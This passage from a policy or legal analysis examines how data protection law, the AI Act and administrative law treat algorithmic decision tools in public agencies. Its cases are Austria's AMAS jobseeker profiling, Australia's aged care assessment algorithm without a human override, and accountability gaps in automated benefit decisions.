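The better view is that the SCHUFA judgment also applies to a public authority that scores its own clients. The authority could object that the CJEU was concerned about a gap between SCHUFA and the bank, which were separate organisations. The authority holds the formula and makes the final decision, so a client who wants an explanation knows whom to ask. But the effect on clients is the same whoever calculates the score, and if the judgment didn't cover in-house scoring, a bank could avoid it by calculating the scores itself.

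Austrian courts had to settle this point in a dispute over an algorithm for jobseekers, which *Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) connects to SCHUFA. The Austrian public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) in 2016 and started a pilot at the end of 2018. It planned to make AMAS compulsory for its advisers from 1 January 2021.

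AMAS estimated how likely a person was to work for a set number of days within a set period. It used ten inputs: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupation, employment history, the regional labour market and the length of the current spell with the service. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, it recorded education at only three levels, the highest being a high school diploma. It did not use data on motivation, debts, addiction or housing.

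The model used two time horizons, which Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) describe in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*. They determined which of three groups a jobseeker belonged to, and the group affected what the person could receive:

| Group | Rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| High chances | At least a 66% chance of 90 days' work within 7 months | Mainly quick placement in a job |
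| Medium chances | Everyone else | Intensive support, with access to every service |
| Low chances | Less than a 25% chance of 180 days' work within 24 months | 90–95% of support measures, but no expensive specialist training |

A jobseeker with a 24 per cent chance on the longer horizon was in the low group, while one with 26 per cent could be considered for the expensive training, and a single caring duty could account for the difference. The group also affected how often advisers contacted a client, and AMS slides (2020) describe a separate counselling service as mandatory for everyone with low chances.

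The AMS defended the tool as a way to use its budget efficiently. People with good job prospects will often find work without help, and an expensive course may do little for someone who is very unlikely to be hired afterwards. This is a reasonable basis for planning a budget but a weak one for refusing a particular person a course, because the model does not include that person's debts, housing or motivation.

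Advisers therefore had the final say. They had to discuss the result with the jobseeker and record any disagreement the jobseeker had with their assessment. AMS staff guidance distinguished between the chances "calculated by the computer" and those set by the adviser. Recording both makes it possible to measure how often advisers depart from the model. But advisers were to use the computer's figure as a starting point, which could have pulled their own estimates towards it.

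### Five years of rulings on the Austrian algorithm

On 16 August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS from the start of 2021 unless the AMS could show a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that profiling creates new information about a person, and that the statute had to mention profiling expressly. It also considered Article 22 breached, because only internal guidelines gave advisers the final say and some advisers might simply adopt the computer's result.

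The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban on 18 December 2020. It held that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention, and that AMAS was only a source of information for advisers. The authority had pointed out that shorter consultations might lead advisers to accept the figure routinely. The judges replied that this concerned how well the AMS enforced its own rules and did not affect whether the processing was lawful. On that reasoning, an agency that instructed staff to think independently could comply even if it gave them no time to do so.

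Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) annulled that ruling three years later in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), two weeks after SCHUFA. It partly agreed with the lower court, holding that the statute described the tasks of the AMS clearly enough to let it process jobseekers' data, including health data, and did not have to describe the profiling itself.

But permission to process data does not include permission to make automated decisions. The judges held that calculating the AMAS figure was itself an automated decision if the figure was decisive for the group in which a jobseeker was placed. The adviser's final say did not change this, since the bank in SCHUFA had the final say too. Guidelines and training might show that the grouping did not depend exclusively on AMAS, but the figure could still be decisive. The judges therefore applied SCHUFA to a single authority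 without requiring a separate third party.

If AMAS was decisive, the AMS needed a legal basis for automated decisions. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof found none in the employment service statute and left open whether one existed elsewhere. It could not tell how decisive the figure was, because the lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it. It therefore sent the case back to the lower court to establish those facts.

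On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, with more detailed reasons than before. PPC Land reports that the judges found that advisers played a substantive role. Advisers interviewed each jobseeker before assessing them, and were allowed or even required to depart from the figure. They could see an explanation of the grouping and ask a specialist in their office to check it. AMAS could not overwrite an adviser's correction, and managers could monitor corrections and step in if an adviser accepted every result.

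These are much better safeguards than a signature, but there is less evidence that they would have worked. The judges saw no sign that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite their instructions, but AMAS had never been compulsory across the country. Polish officials also had the legal power to change a jobseeker's profile, but almost never used it. The CJEU had stressed in SCHUFA that an organisation must be able to prove that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles, and a lack of evidence that advisers would follow the figure is fairly weak proof.

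The court did not permit an ordinary appeal, though Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary one. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban had obliged the AMS to delete everything connected with the project in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million, so AMAS was no longer available for the "continued use" that Eurofound says the ruling supports. AMS head Johannes Kopf said that the AMS would not revive the tool and that one would probably use AI today instead of regression.

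The dispute over what counts as decisive continues in credit scoring. In a case before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), the lower court had held that as long as a score is decisive, it doesn't matter whether it leads to a contract or its refusal. That reading would help clients of public agencies, because a refusal of training or benefits rarely involves a contract.

### Meaningful involvement in British law

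Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The need for meaningful involvement was previously a matter of guidance. Now that it is in the statute, no one can argue, even from the literal wording, that a mere signature stops a decision from being solely automated.

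At the same time, the Act made full automation easier. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. An organisation may usually automate a significant decision if it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. The older type of restriction remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. A benefits tool that uses information about a claimant's illness would therefore face stricter rules than one that uses only attendance data.

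The change weakens an agency's incentive to add a nominal signature, because the agency no longer needs one to avoid a ban. Some incentive remains, since a signature that passes as meaningful still lets the agency avoid the notices and reviews. The new articles apply only from 5 February 2026, so Privacy International's August 2025 complaint about the Home Office's IPIC tool concerns decisions subject to the old article.

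The regulator's guidance on the test is not yet final. On 31 March 2026 the ICO opened a consultation on a new draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Lawyers at Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expect the final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. Ministers can also define meaningful involvement in regulations, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for this.

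The test for human involvement is fairly clear in outline. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises it as requiring active and genuine involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. A caseworker who reviews a benefit cut only after the claimant complains therefore provides a safeguard, but her review does not make the original cut a human decision.

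Edwin Coe's lawyers give tools that screen and rank job applications as a textbook example of automated decision-making. This supports the point that no human has decided on the applicants a tool filters out, however carefully a recruiter reads the remaining applications. The ICO mentions evidence of inconsistent practice among organisations on meaningful human involvement in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published in draft in May.

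The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, covered office routine in more detail in its draft guidance on meaningful human intervention, released for consultation in March 2025. The guidance groups the issues under people, technology and design, process, and governance. An agency has to consider whether a reviewer has enough knowledge and authority, and whether time pressure or a confusing screen pushes her towards the computer's answer. These factors are more useful to an agency than the word "meaningful", because a manager can change a caseload or a screen. They also make screen design part of the legal question, which matters because many options are lost when the screen doesn't show them.

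### Duties under the AI Act

The GDPR's limits on automated decisions apply once too much of a decision has been automated. The AI Act requires the company that supplies a tool and the agency that uses it to take precautions beforehand, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. High-risk systems also include AI that helps officials examine asylum and visa applications.

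Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, particularly when the system gives recommendations to human decision-makers. But awareness is a modest aim, since training did not eliminate the bias in the studies that Green cites.

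Article 26 covers the agency, which the Act calls the deployer. The agency must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. "Support" could reasonably include time, but the article sets no minimum, so an agency could give a well-trained official with full authority only six minutes per case.

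Suppliers can avoid the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if a system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. One ground is that the system performs only a "preparatory task". The Act's preamble gives indexing files, searching them and translating documents as examples. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so it could not cover a tool like AMAS.

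A summary tool is harder to classify. Suppose an asylum agency in the EU used AI to summarise interviews, as the Home Office has in Britain. The supplier could call this text processing, and the tool does not score anybody. But an omission from the summary may determine whether the official believes the applicant. If it does, the tool has materially influenced the outcome, and the exemption should not apply. However, the supplier makes the first assessment before anyone knows what the summaries will leave out.

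None of these high-risk duties binds agencies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as benefits and visa tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

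On 19 November 2025, the European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR itself in a separate bill (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The draft would turn Article 22 from a right with exceptions into a list of cases in which full automation is allowed. It would also clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Public authorities would gain little from this, since they rely mainly on laws that authorise automated decisions. The AI Omnibus that took effect in July 2026 left Article 22 unchanged.

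### Would any of these rules catch a shortened menu?

The two-option sanctions screen could have come about in two ways. A programmer may have written its menu, a cut of half or a suspension, once for everybody. Alternatively, a model may shorten the menu for each claimant, so that one caseworker sees a warning for Mr A but not for Mrs B. The legal position differs sharply:

| Rule | Same short menu for everyone | Menu that a model shortens for each claimant |
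|---|---|---|
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | Probably not caught | Probably caught |
| UK test of meaningful involvement | Uncertain | More likely caught, but usually allowed with safeguards |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not caught if people wrote the rule | Caught from December 2027 if high-risk |

The fixed menu mostly falls outside data protection law's rules on automated decisions because setting it involves no evaluation of the individual claimant. A person decided in advance that no claimant would get a warning, and the caseworker then makes a real choice between the two remaining options. A claimant could argue that the software automatically ruled out a warning in his case, but a court may well see this as a general policy, which falls under the law on fettering discretion. The AI Act helps the claimant even less, because it covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs,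 and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

There is a stronger case for treating the model's menu of options as an automated decision. The model uses Mrs B's data to rule out a warning, and the caseworker cannot reverse that, whereas the bank in SCHUFA could have ignored the score. If a score counts as a decision when someone draws strongly on it, an exclusion that binds the caseworker should count too, provided the lost options matter enough. The difference between a warning and the loss of half a month's benefit surely does. No CJEU judgment has yet applied this reasoning to a partial exclusion, so the point remains arguable.

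The 2025 AMAS ruling depended on advisers' power to correct the figure and change a jobseeker's group. A caseworker whose screen offers only two options has no such power over the responses it leaves out. The British test could also treat her decision as automated, because she can change a cut to a suspension but not to a warning. An agency would reply that she is still meaningfully involved in choosing between the two options she has.

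Article 14 of the AI Act also conflicts with the design behind some of the best evidence for narrowing. In the photograph experiments, people did better when they could choose only from the model's list. A supplier who builds a benefits tool that way will find it hard to show that caseworkers can disregard or override its output. The lenient version, which lets caseworkers choose any lawful response after seeing the list, is much safer legally, though it may be somewhat less accurate.

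When the law treats a decision as automated, the practical value to a British claimant depends on the safeguard that follows. Mrs B can ask for human intervention, and the agency will pass her file to a second official. But if that official opens the case in the same software, he too can only halve her payments or suspend them.

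## Australia's aged care assessments without an override

The official who reopens Mrs B's file in the same software can still choose whether to halve or suspend her payments, but an Australian assessor has no choice about the funding for ongoing home care. Once the assessor finishes an assessment, software calculates how much the older person can get, and the assessor must accept the result even if she thinks it is clinically wrong.

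Australia's aged care assessors have had no override since 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect. A new programme, Support at Home, began at the same time. It pays for help with tasks such as showering, cleaning and gardening so that people can stay in their own homes. The government removed the override because it thought assessors' discretion had made the old system unfair.

### From the interview to the funding level

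An assessor visits or telephones the older person and asks about their health, mobility and circumstances. She enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a structured digital questionnaire. It includes 11 clinically validated instruments, and she uses the ones the case requires. The version the government trialled in 2023 included a mobility index, a depression scale and a cognitive test for Indigenous Australians.

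The assessor uses most of her clinical judgement at this stage. Suppose an 84-year-old man tells her that he showers without help, but she notices that he cannot get out of his chair without holding the table. She has to decide what to record and whether to test his mobility, and both decisions may affect his funding.

Two algorithms then process the answers, as SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes. One determines the level of funding and the other the person's priority in the queue. The national auditor, in ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, calls the funding algorithm rules-based, so it applies a fixed calculation and does not keep learning from new cases. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) has released internal papers under freedom of information law that divide this calculation into three layers:

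1. The first layer identifies what the person can and cannot do.
2. The second considers how well the help they already have meets their needs.
3. The third adds "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with the same abilities and the same help. Regression equations, which give each factor a statistical weight, do this part of the work.

The assessment result is one of eight Support at Home levels, a place in a separate home support programme, or no ongoing support. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, level 1 is worth A$10,731 a year and level 8 A$78,106. Neighbouring levels differ by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, so a one-level mistake can cost someone A$100 to A$385 a week.

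The other algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. One family complained about this to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who oversees federal agencies. Their mother had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, but faced a wait of ten to eleven months. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the tool repeatedly failed to recognise urgency in people whose health was declining fast. Liao also reports that on 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. The pathway should help those patients, but it is another fixed category, so someone with a rarer disease that progresses just as quickly still depends on the algorithm.

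Finally, the assessor draws up a support plan with the older person and can approve some services within the limits of the computer's result. For instance, she might suggest more help with showering and less with gardening. She can influence how the person uses the money but not how much they receive.

### How the override disappeared

In April 2023 the department began a three-month trial of the questionnaire, mainly to collect data for refining the classification. The trial produced 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, then reviewed whether the data were complete, reliable and free of bias. It did not review the models the department was building from them.

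Taylor Fry also wrote that its remit did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Its opinion took into account that a person might still make the final funding decision. The firm added that it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect anybody's funding.

Liao reports that early guidance promised assessors an override, but that the department withdrew it before the tool went live. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* cites evidence from a Senate hearing that the government decided to remove the override in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget.

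In October 2025 officials prepared answers to questions that assessors were likely to ask. One was how anyone could know that the algorithm would give the right result without the assessor's clinical judgement. The suggested answer was that the algorithm was based on data from over 22,000 assessments. This answer is weak because an agency cannot independently test a formula with the same data it used to build the formula.

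A better test would follow people with different levels of need and check whether the services they received led to good outcomes. According to the article in the Hindustan Times, there is no public evidence that anybody has done this. Instead, experts used people's answers to estimate how much support those people would need. Its other argument is that each of the 11 instruments has an error rate and that these errors compound. This is less convincing, because errors in separate tests can cancel out as well as add up, and few people take all the tests. The missing outcome data are the bigger problem, because without them nobody can tell how often the algorithm is wrong.

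On 31 October 2025, the day before the new Act took effect, the department released version 8.1 of its assessment manual. Under this version, assessors may override the outcome only to recommend residential care or short-term programmes, such as restorative or end-of-life care. They should not use the override to change an ongoing home support level, for example from 3 to 4. The department made no exception for Indigenous Australians, but advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests.

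The software was more permissive than the manual because it still had an override function, though assessors would have to enter a reason for using it. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessor's employer as part of managing the employer's contract. The department promised to be "supportive and educational" at first, but the employers hold five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total, so they have good reason to make sure their staff comply.

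### Whether the law requires the ban

Australian law still gives the formal decision to a person. An official called an assessment delegate approves access to services under section 65 of the Act and decides the level under section 78. But the delegate must classify people by the criteria, methods or procedures the rules prescribe. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 contains the criteria for each level. The department's lawyers evidently read that section as ruling out any ongoing level except the one the algorithm produces.

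If that reading is right, the law left the delegate only one option, so the software has not taken a lawful one away. Rules, rather than software, also narrowed the discretion over Dutch speeding fines. A claim of fettering would then probably fail, because the delegate has no discretion over the level.

In March 2026, opposition senator Paul Scarr disputed this, pointing out that section 81-10 does not mention overrides and that the ban appears in a user guide (Scarr, 2026, *Senate Speech*). He sits on the committee that examines such rules, and nobody had suggested to it that guidelines would stop assessors from overruling the tool.

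A rule can exclude overrides without mentioning them. If it puts everyone who meets certain criteria at level 5, a delegate who awards one of those people level 6 has broken it. Scarr's complaint about procedure is stronger, because the committee could not debate a consequence it did not know about.

In an internal email of 19 October 2025, an official explained that the rules set out the first two layers of the calculation but not the regression equations in the third. A delegate therefore could not have worked out every level from the rules alone. This is a further difficulty for the department's reading, because an unpublished equation is arguably not a method that the rules prescribe.

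The limited override that the department described allows an assessor to recommend a different type of care, such as a nursing home. It is mostly a separate matter from the Ombudsman's finding that assessors have no power to replace the system's decisions. That finding meant that an assessor may not substitute her own decision on eligibility, funding or priority. An older person who hears that an override exists could easily get the wrong idea, because the department ruled out the override that most families want.

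### Requests for review

A person who disagrees with their level can ask the department to review it within 28 days of receiving the decision. About 800 people had done so by late March 2026, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. By early June there had been 989 requests, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. That is about 140 a month instead of 14. Liao gives these results for early June:

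| Status or outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Finalised, outcome not listed | 65 |
| Not yet finalised | 383 |
| Total | 989 |

Reviewers changed 132 (59 per cent) of the 224 decisions that they either affirmed or altered. This proportion is high, but it does not estimate the error rate across all assessments, because people are more likely to ask for a review when something has clearly gone wrong. The system handles more than 200,000 assessments a year, so fewer than one person in a hundred seems to have asked for a review. Others may have had good grounds but not asked. Many families do not know how the algorithm produced its result, and an 85-year-old who needs help getting dressed may not want a dispute with a government department.

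Reviews may also miss the faults that critics worry about most. A reviewer presumably must follow the same rules as the delegate. If the assessor wrongly recorded that the 84-year-old man showers without help, the reviewer can correct that answer and run the calculation again. But if all the answers are right and the formula gives too little weight to his dementia, the reviewer has nothing to correct. The 132 changed decisions could therefore be better evidence of assessors' mistakes than of the algorithm's.

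Like the caseworker who ticks "certificate received", assessors can change the system's inputs, as Liao notes, but not its output. If many assessors changed inputs to raise their clients' levels, the old differences between assessors would reappear in the clinical record.

### The override bill and the government's defence

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor Party opposed it. The Hansard record of the debate, *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (2026), sets out the arguments. The bill would let qualified assessors depart from the tool's result on clinical grounds. Decision notices would have to explain how the algorithm and the assessor's judgement each contributed, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could request a new assessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong.

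Senator Nita Green, speaking for the government, said the old system had given very different help to people with very similar needs. In 2024–25, assessors nationally put 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at level 4, then the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the figure was as high as 60 per cent. When the new Act took effect, people's accounts held A$4 billion in unspent care funding, which Senator Green argued could have given more people care sooner.

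Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that the differences between places prove nothing, because people in some areas may need more care. The percentages alone cannot rule that out, but needs would have to vary a great deal to explain a figure more than twice the national one, so the government is probably right about inconsistency. The department could check by comparing how assessors in different areas classified people with similar clinical records.

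The A$4 billion is harder to interpret. According to Healthed, aged care minister Sam Rae has described it as money that the old system allocated incorrectly. Some of it may have been, but people also leave funding unspent when they cannot find a carer. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that Rae himself blamed providers' limited capacity when an MP later asked about A$1.4 billion of unspent aged care money.

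The government's best argument is that funds are limited. The department estimated that the bill would be costly and could lengthen waits by five months. Suppose A$100 million a year pays for 2,500 packages that average A$40,000. If assessors raised the average by a tenth, the same money would pay for about 2,270 packages, and about 230 more people would have to wait. An assessor who decides that her client deserves more does not see the effect on those people.

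Allman-Payne took the cost estimate as a sign that the government had designed the tool to save money. The estimate does imply that officials expect assessors to raise levels more often than lower them. That could be because assessors are too generous or the algorithm is too strict, and these problems would need opposite remedies.

The department could test whether assessors would choose more suitable package levels than the algorithm does, without spending anything on larger packages. It could ask each assessor to record the level they would have chosen, while the algorithm's result still took effect. This would take about 3,300 hours a year, assuming one minute for each of 200,000 assessments. Geriatricians could then review a sample of the disagreements without knowing which level was the assessor's.

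A binding algorithm also guarantees less equality than the government suggests. It gives the same result for the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers about the same person. Their answers depend heavily on their training. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, relaying a Guardian report, says the department did not check whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications.

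The bill also needs the approval of the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and the law had not changed by late October. On 18 August the Senate went further and passed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool and replace it with one that clinical experts had helped design and test. The motion, reproduced in Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026), puts political pressure on ministers but does not bind them.

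### The Ombudsman's report

Anderson announced his investigation in April 2026. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), its human rights and age discrimination commissioners supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible review. Anderson published his findings on 26 October.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The public could not find an adequate explanation of how answers became results. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations that a royal commission made after Robodebt, an automated scheme that miscalculated welfare debts. One was to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated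 decisions and explain in plain language how to seek a review. The other was to have a body that monitors and audits such decisions.

Anderson said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, the official who wrote the October email had said the algorithm was not a black box, because outside experts could in principle examine it. Both descriptions are fair, since a regression equation is simple by machine-learning standards, but a family cannot check one it has never seen. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether experts could use that information to reproduce people's results.

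The department defended its preparation by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. His harshest criticism, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, was that the department had failed to understand important parts of the rules it had drawn up, and might still not understand them.

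The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. But providers gain when clients have larger budgets, and a collection of bad cases doesn't show how often the algorithm is wrong. The investigation's report is strong evidence that the department removed the override without adequate safeguards, but much weaker evidence that assessors would do better than the algorithm.

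Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important is to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. According to HeadTopics, the 19 recommendations in a Senate committee's interim report on Support at Home also include an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment.

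### Escalation instead of an override

The government prefers a narrower solution, which it announced on the day of the Senate vote. An assessor who thinks the tool has not captured somebody's complex circumstances would escalate the case to the System Governor, a statutory role held by the head of the department. Department officials could then adjust the result. The government expects this process to start in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

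Escalation has some advantages. A small central team would see difficult cases from the whole country, could treat them consistently and might notice that the formula keeps failing people with the same condition. It could also stop one region from drifting back to 60 per cent at the top level.

But the team could easily become a bottleneck. If assessors escalated one case in a hundred, the team would receive about 2,000 cases a year. At two hours each, these would take 4,000 hours, or the work of two or three people. If assessors escalated one in ten, the team would need more than twenty people. A department that had staffed the team for the lower rate would be tempted to interpret "exceptional" strictly.

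Disagreeing with a result would also take assessors more work than accepting it, as it did for Allegheny's screeners with high-scoring reports. The assessor with the 84-year-old client might escalate his case if the result were three levels too low. She might not if it were only one level too low, although he could lose up to A$20,000 a year. According to UA.News, the Ombudsman doubted that the new procedure would be enough.

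As a compromise, the law could let assessors change the result by one level themselves if they give reasons, and require escalation for anything larger. The department would check a random sample of the changes and compare regions each quarter. This would cost more than escalation alone, but it would let the person who has met the client correct the most common mistakes.

### The disability insurance bill

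Australia is also changing how it sets budgets in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. An earlier government planned to have contractors assess participants with a tool that would assign each one to one of 400 "personas" and a matching budget. It dropped the plan in July 2021 after disability groups objected.

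Bill Shorten, the minister who inherited the scheme, promised in 2023 to keep using automation without replacing manual approval. At the time, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*, software generated a typical support package from the participant's age, disability and level of function. Officials could change the package if it did not meet the person's needs, and an official had to approve the plan.

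The NDIS is now moving towards planning tools that generate a budget after a needs assessment, according to Healthed. In 2026 the Senate passed the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill. In *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate*, Mark Butler, the minister for health and disability, says that the bill clarifies how "support determinations" work and to whom they apply, and that the government accepted several amendments to strengthen safeguards. His announcement does not mention automated decisions.

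It matters a great deal to participants whether a computer may make these determinations itself or only prepare them. Deciding what support somebody reasonably needs requires judgment, unlike checking their age. If the law requires a budget to follow from a prescribed method, as it does for home care, an official who signs the plan may have no more power to change it than an aged care assessor has.

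The government will phase in the NDIS changes over the next few years, and the rules on who can join the scheme will stay the same until 1 January 2028. The independent report on the aged care algorithms should appear before then, in time to inform the decision on whether NDIS planners need an override.

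## Who answers for the decision

An Australian family whose mother gets too little home care will probably complain first to the assessor who visited her. But people who never met the family decided the funding level, and the assessor had no say in it. A claimant who loses half his benefit over a missed appointment may be in the same position, because he can find out which caseworker signed the letter but not who removed the warning from her screen.

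### What it means to answer for a decision

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from a fine to bad publicity.

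This definition excludes some things that people often call accountability. Publishing an algorithm makes an agency transparent, but the agency has not answered to anyone until a particular forum examines what it published. Consulting claimants before buying a tool lets them participate, which is valuable, but accountability comes after the agency has acted. An ombudsman meets the definition only with outside help, because most ombudsmen cannot enforce their findings and depend on parliament or the press to give them effect.

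There is an accountability gap when nobody whom a forum can question both controlled the decision and can explain it.

### Five contributors to one missed appointment

In the missed-appointment case, the claimant was in hospital. The law allowed five responses, the caseworker's screen showed the two harshest, and she chose to halve the payment over suspending it. At least four others helped to produce that result:

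| Contributor | What they controlled | What they can explain | Who can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | The choice between half and suspension | Why she chose half | Her superiors |
| Manager | Caseload and targets | Why staff have six minutes per case | The head of the agency |
| Designer | Which responses the menu contains | Why three are missing, if she remembers | Her own employer |
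| Supplier | The code | How the software works | The agency, through the contract |
| Legislator | The breadth of the power | Why the law allows five responses | Voters |

The caseworker is the easiest person to identify. She can't explain why the claimant did not get a warning, and it would be unfair to discipline her for that. But she is responsible for considering the hospital letter if it was in the file and she had time to read it. She could also have told someone that the mildest option on her screen was too harsh.

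A caseworker's manager can defend the targets by pointing to the budget. The manager's superiors usually ask whether the office met its targets, and rarely ask what staff had to skip to meet them.

The designer had the most influence over the missing warning. She may have dropped the milder responses because staff seldom used them, or because her instructions mentioned only two. She could probably explain why if asked within a few months, but after a few years she may have left. Bovens describes public organisations as full of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", because people pass on rules they didn't make and leave before their own rules go wrong.

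The supplier may be the only one able to change the menu of options. But if the agency ordered a menu with two options, the supplier has kept its contract and there is nothing to penalise. If the contract also keeps the code secret, the agency may be unable to explain its own system. The legislator is furthest from the decision, and the broad power it granted is hardly a fault, since that power made a warning lawful.

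A court or parliament is unlikely to question the designer about one benefit cut, even though she had control and could explain the decision. It would instead question the caseworker, who had very little control.

### The problem of many hands

So many people contribute to a public decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Bodies that hold officials to account faced it long before governments used decision support, and Bovens lists four ways they can respond.

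A court can hold the whole agency to account. It can order the agency to repay a claimant without first identifying the software's designer, which makes this the claimant's quickest remedy. But taxpayers fund the repayment, and the agency can repay one person without changing the menu of options the software gives caseworkers.

The forum can hold the person at the top to account, as parliaments do with ministers. A minister may never have heard of the old menu, but she can order a new one. The forum can also hold every member of the organisation responsible for everything it does, which may suit a small cabinet but would be absurd in an agency with thousands of staff.

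The last approach is to judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers this the fairest approach, but it is also the hardest to apply because it requires a record of who contributed what.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

A forum without such a record may blame whoever was closest to the decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator instead protects the technological system, by taking the blame despite having had limited control.

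One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when it had too little. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that the public account went little beyond them.

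Green gives an example from policing. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective may well have deserved some discipline for a poor investigation, but he did not choose the system.

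Green also points out that an agency can take credit for a tool while avoiding blame for it. The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as a mere "second opinion" when people worried about its limits.

This account of how blame can shift is convincing, but a few famous accidents and one arrest can't show how often it happens to caseworkers. In the two largest welfare scandals, official inquiries mostly blamed senior officials, ministers and institutions. Caseworkers may be more exposed to blame in ordinary cases that never reach an inquiry.

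### What an appeal body sees

If the claimant appeals against the cut, the appeal body reads that he missed an appointment and that the caseworker chose to halve his payment. As Talbert argues about American courts, a reviewer has no reason to ask why an option is absent if the record never mentions it.

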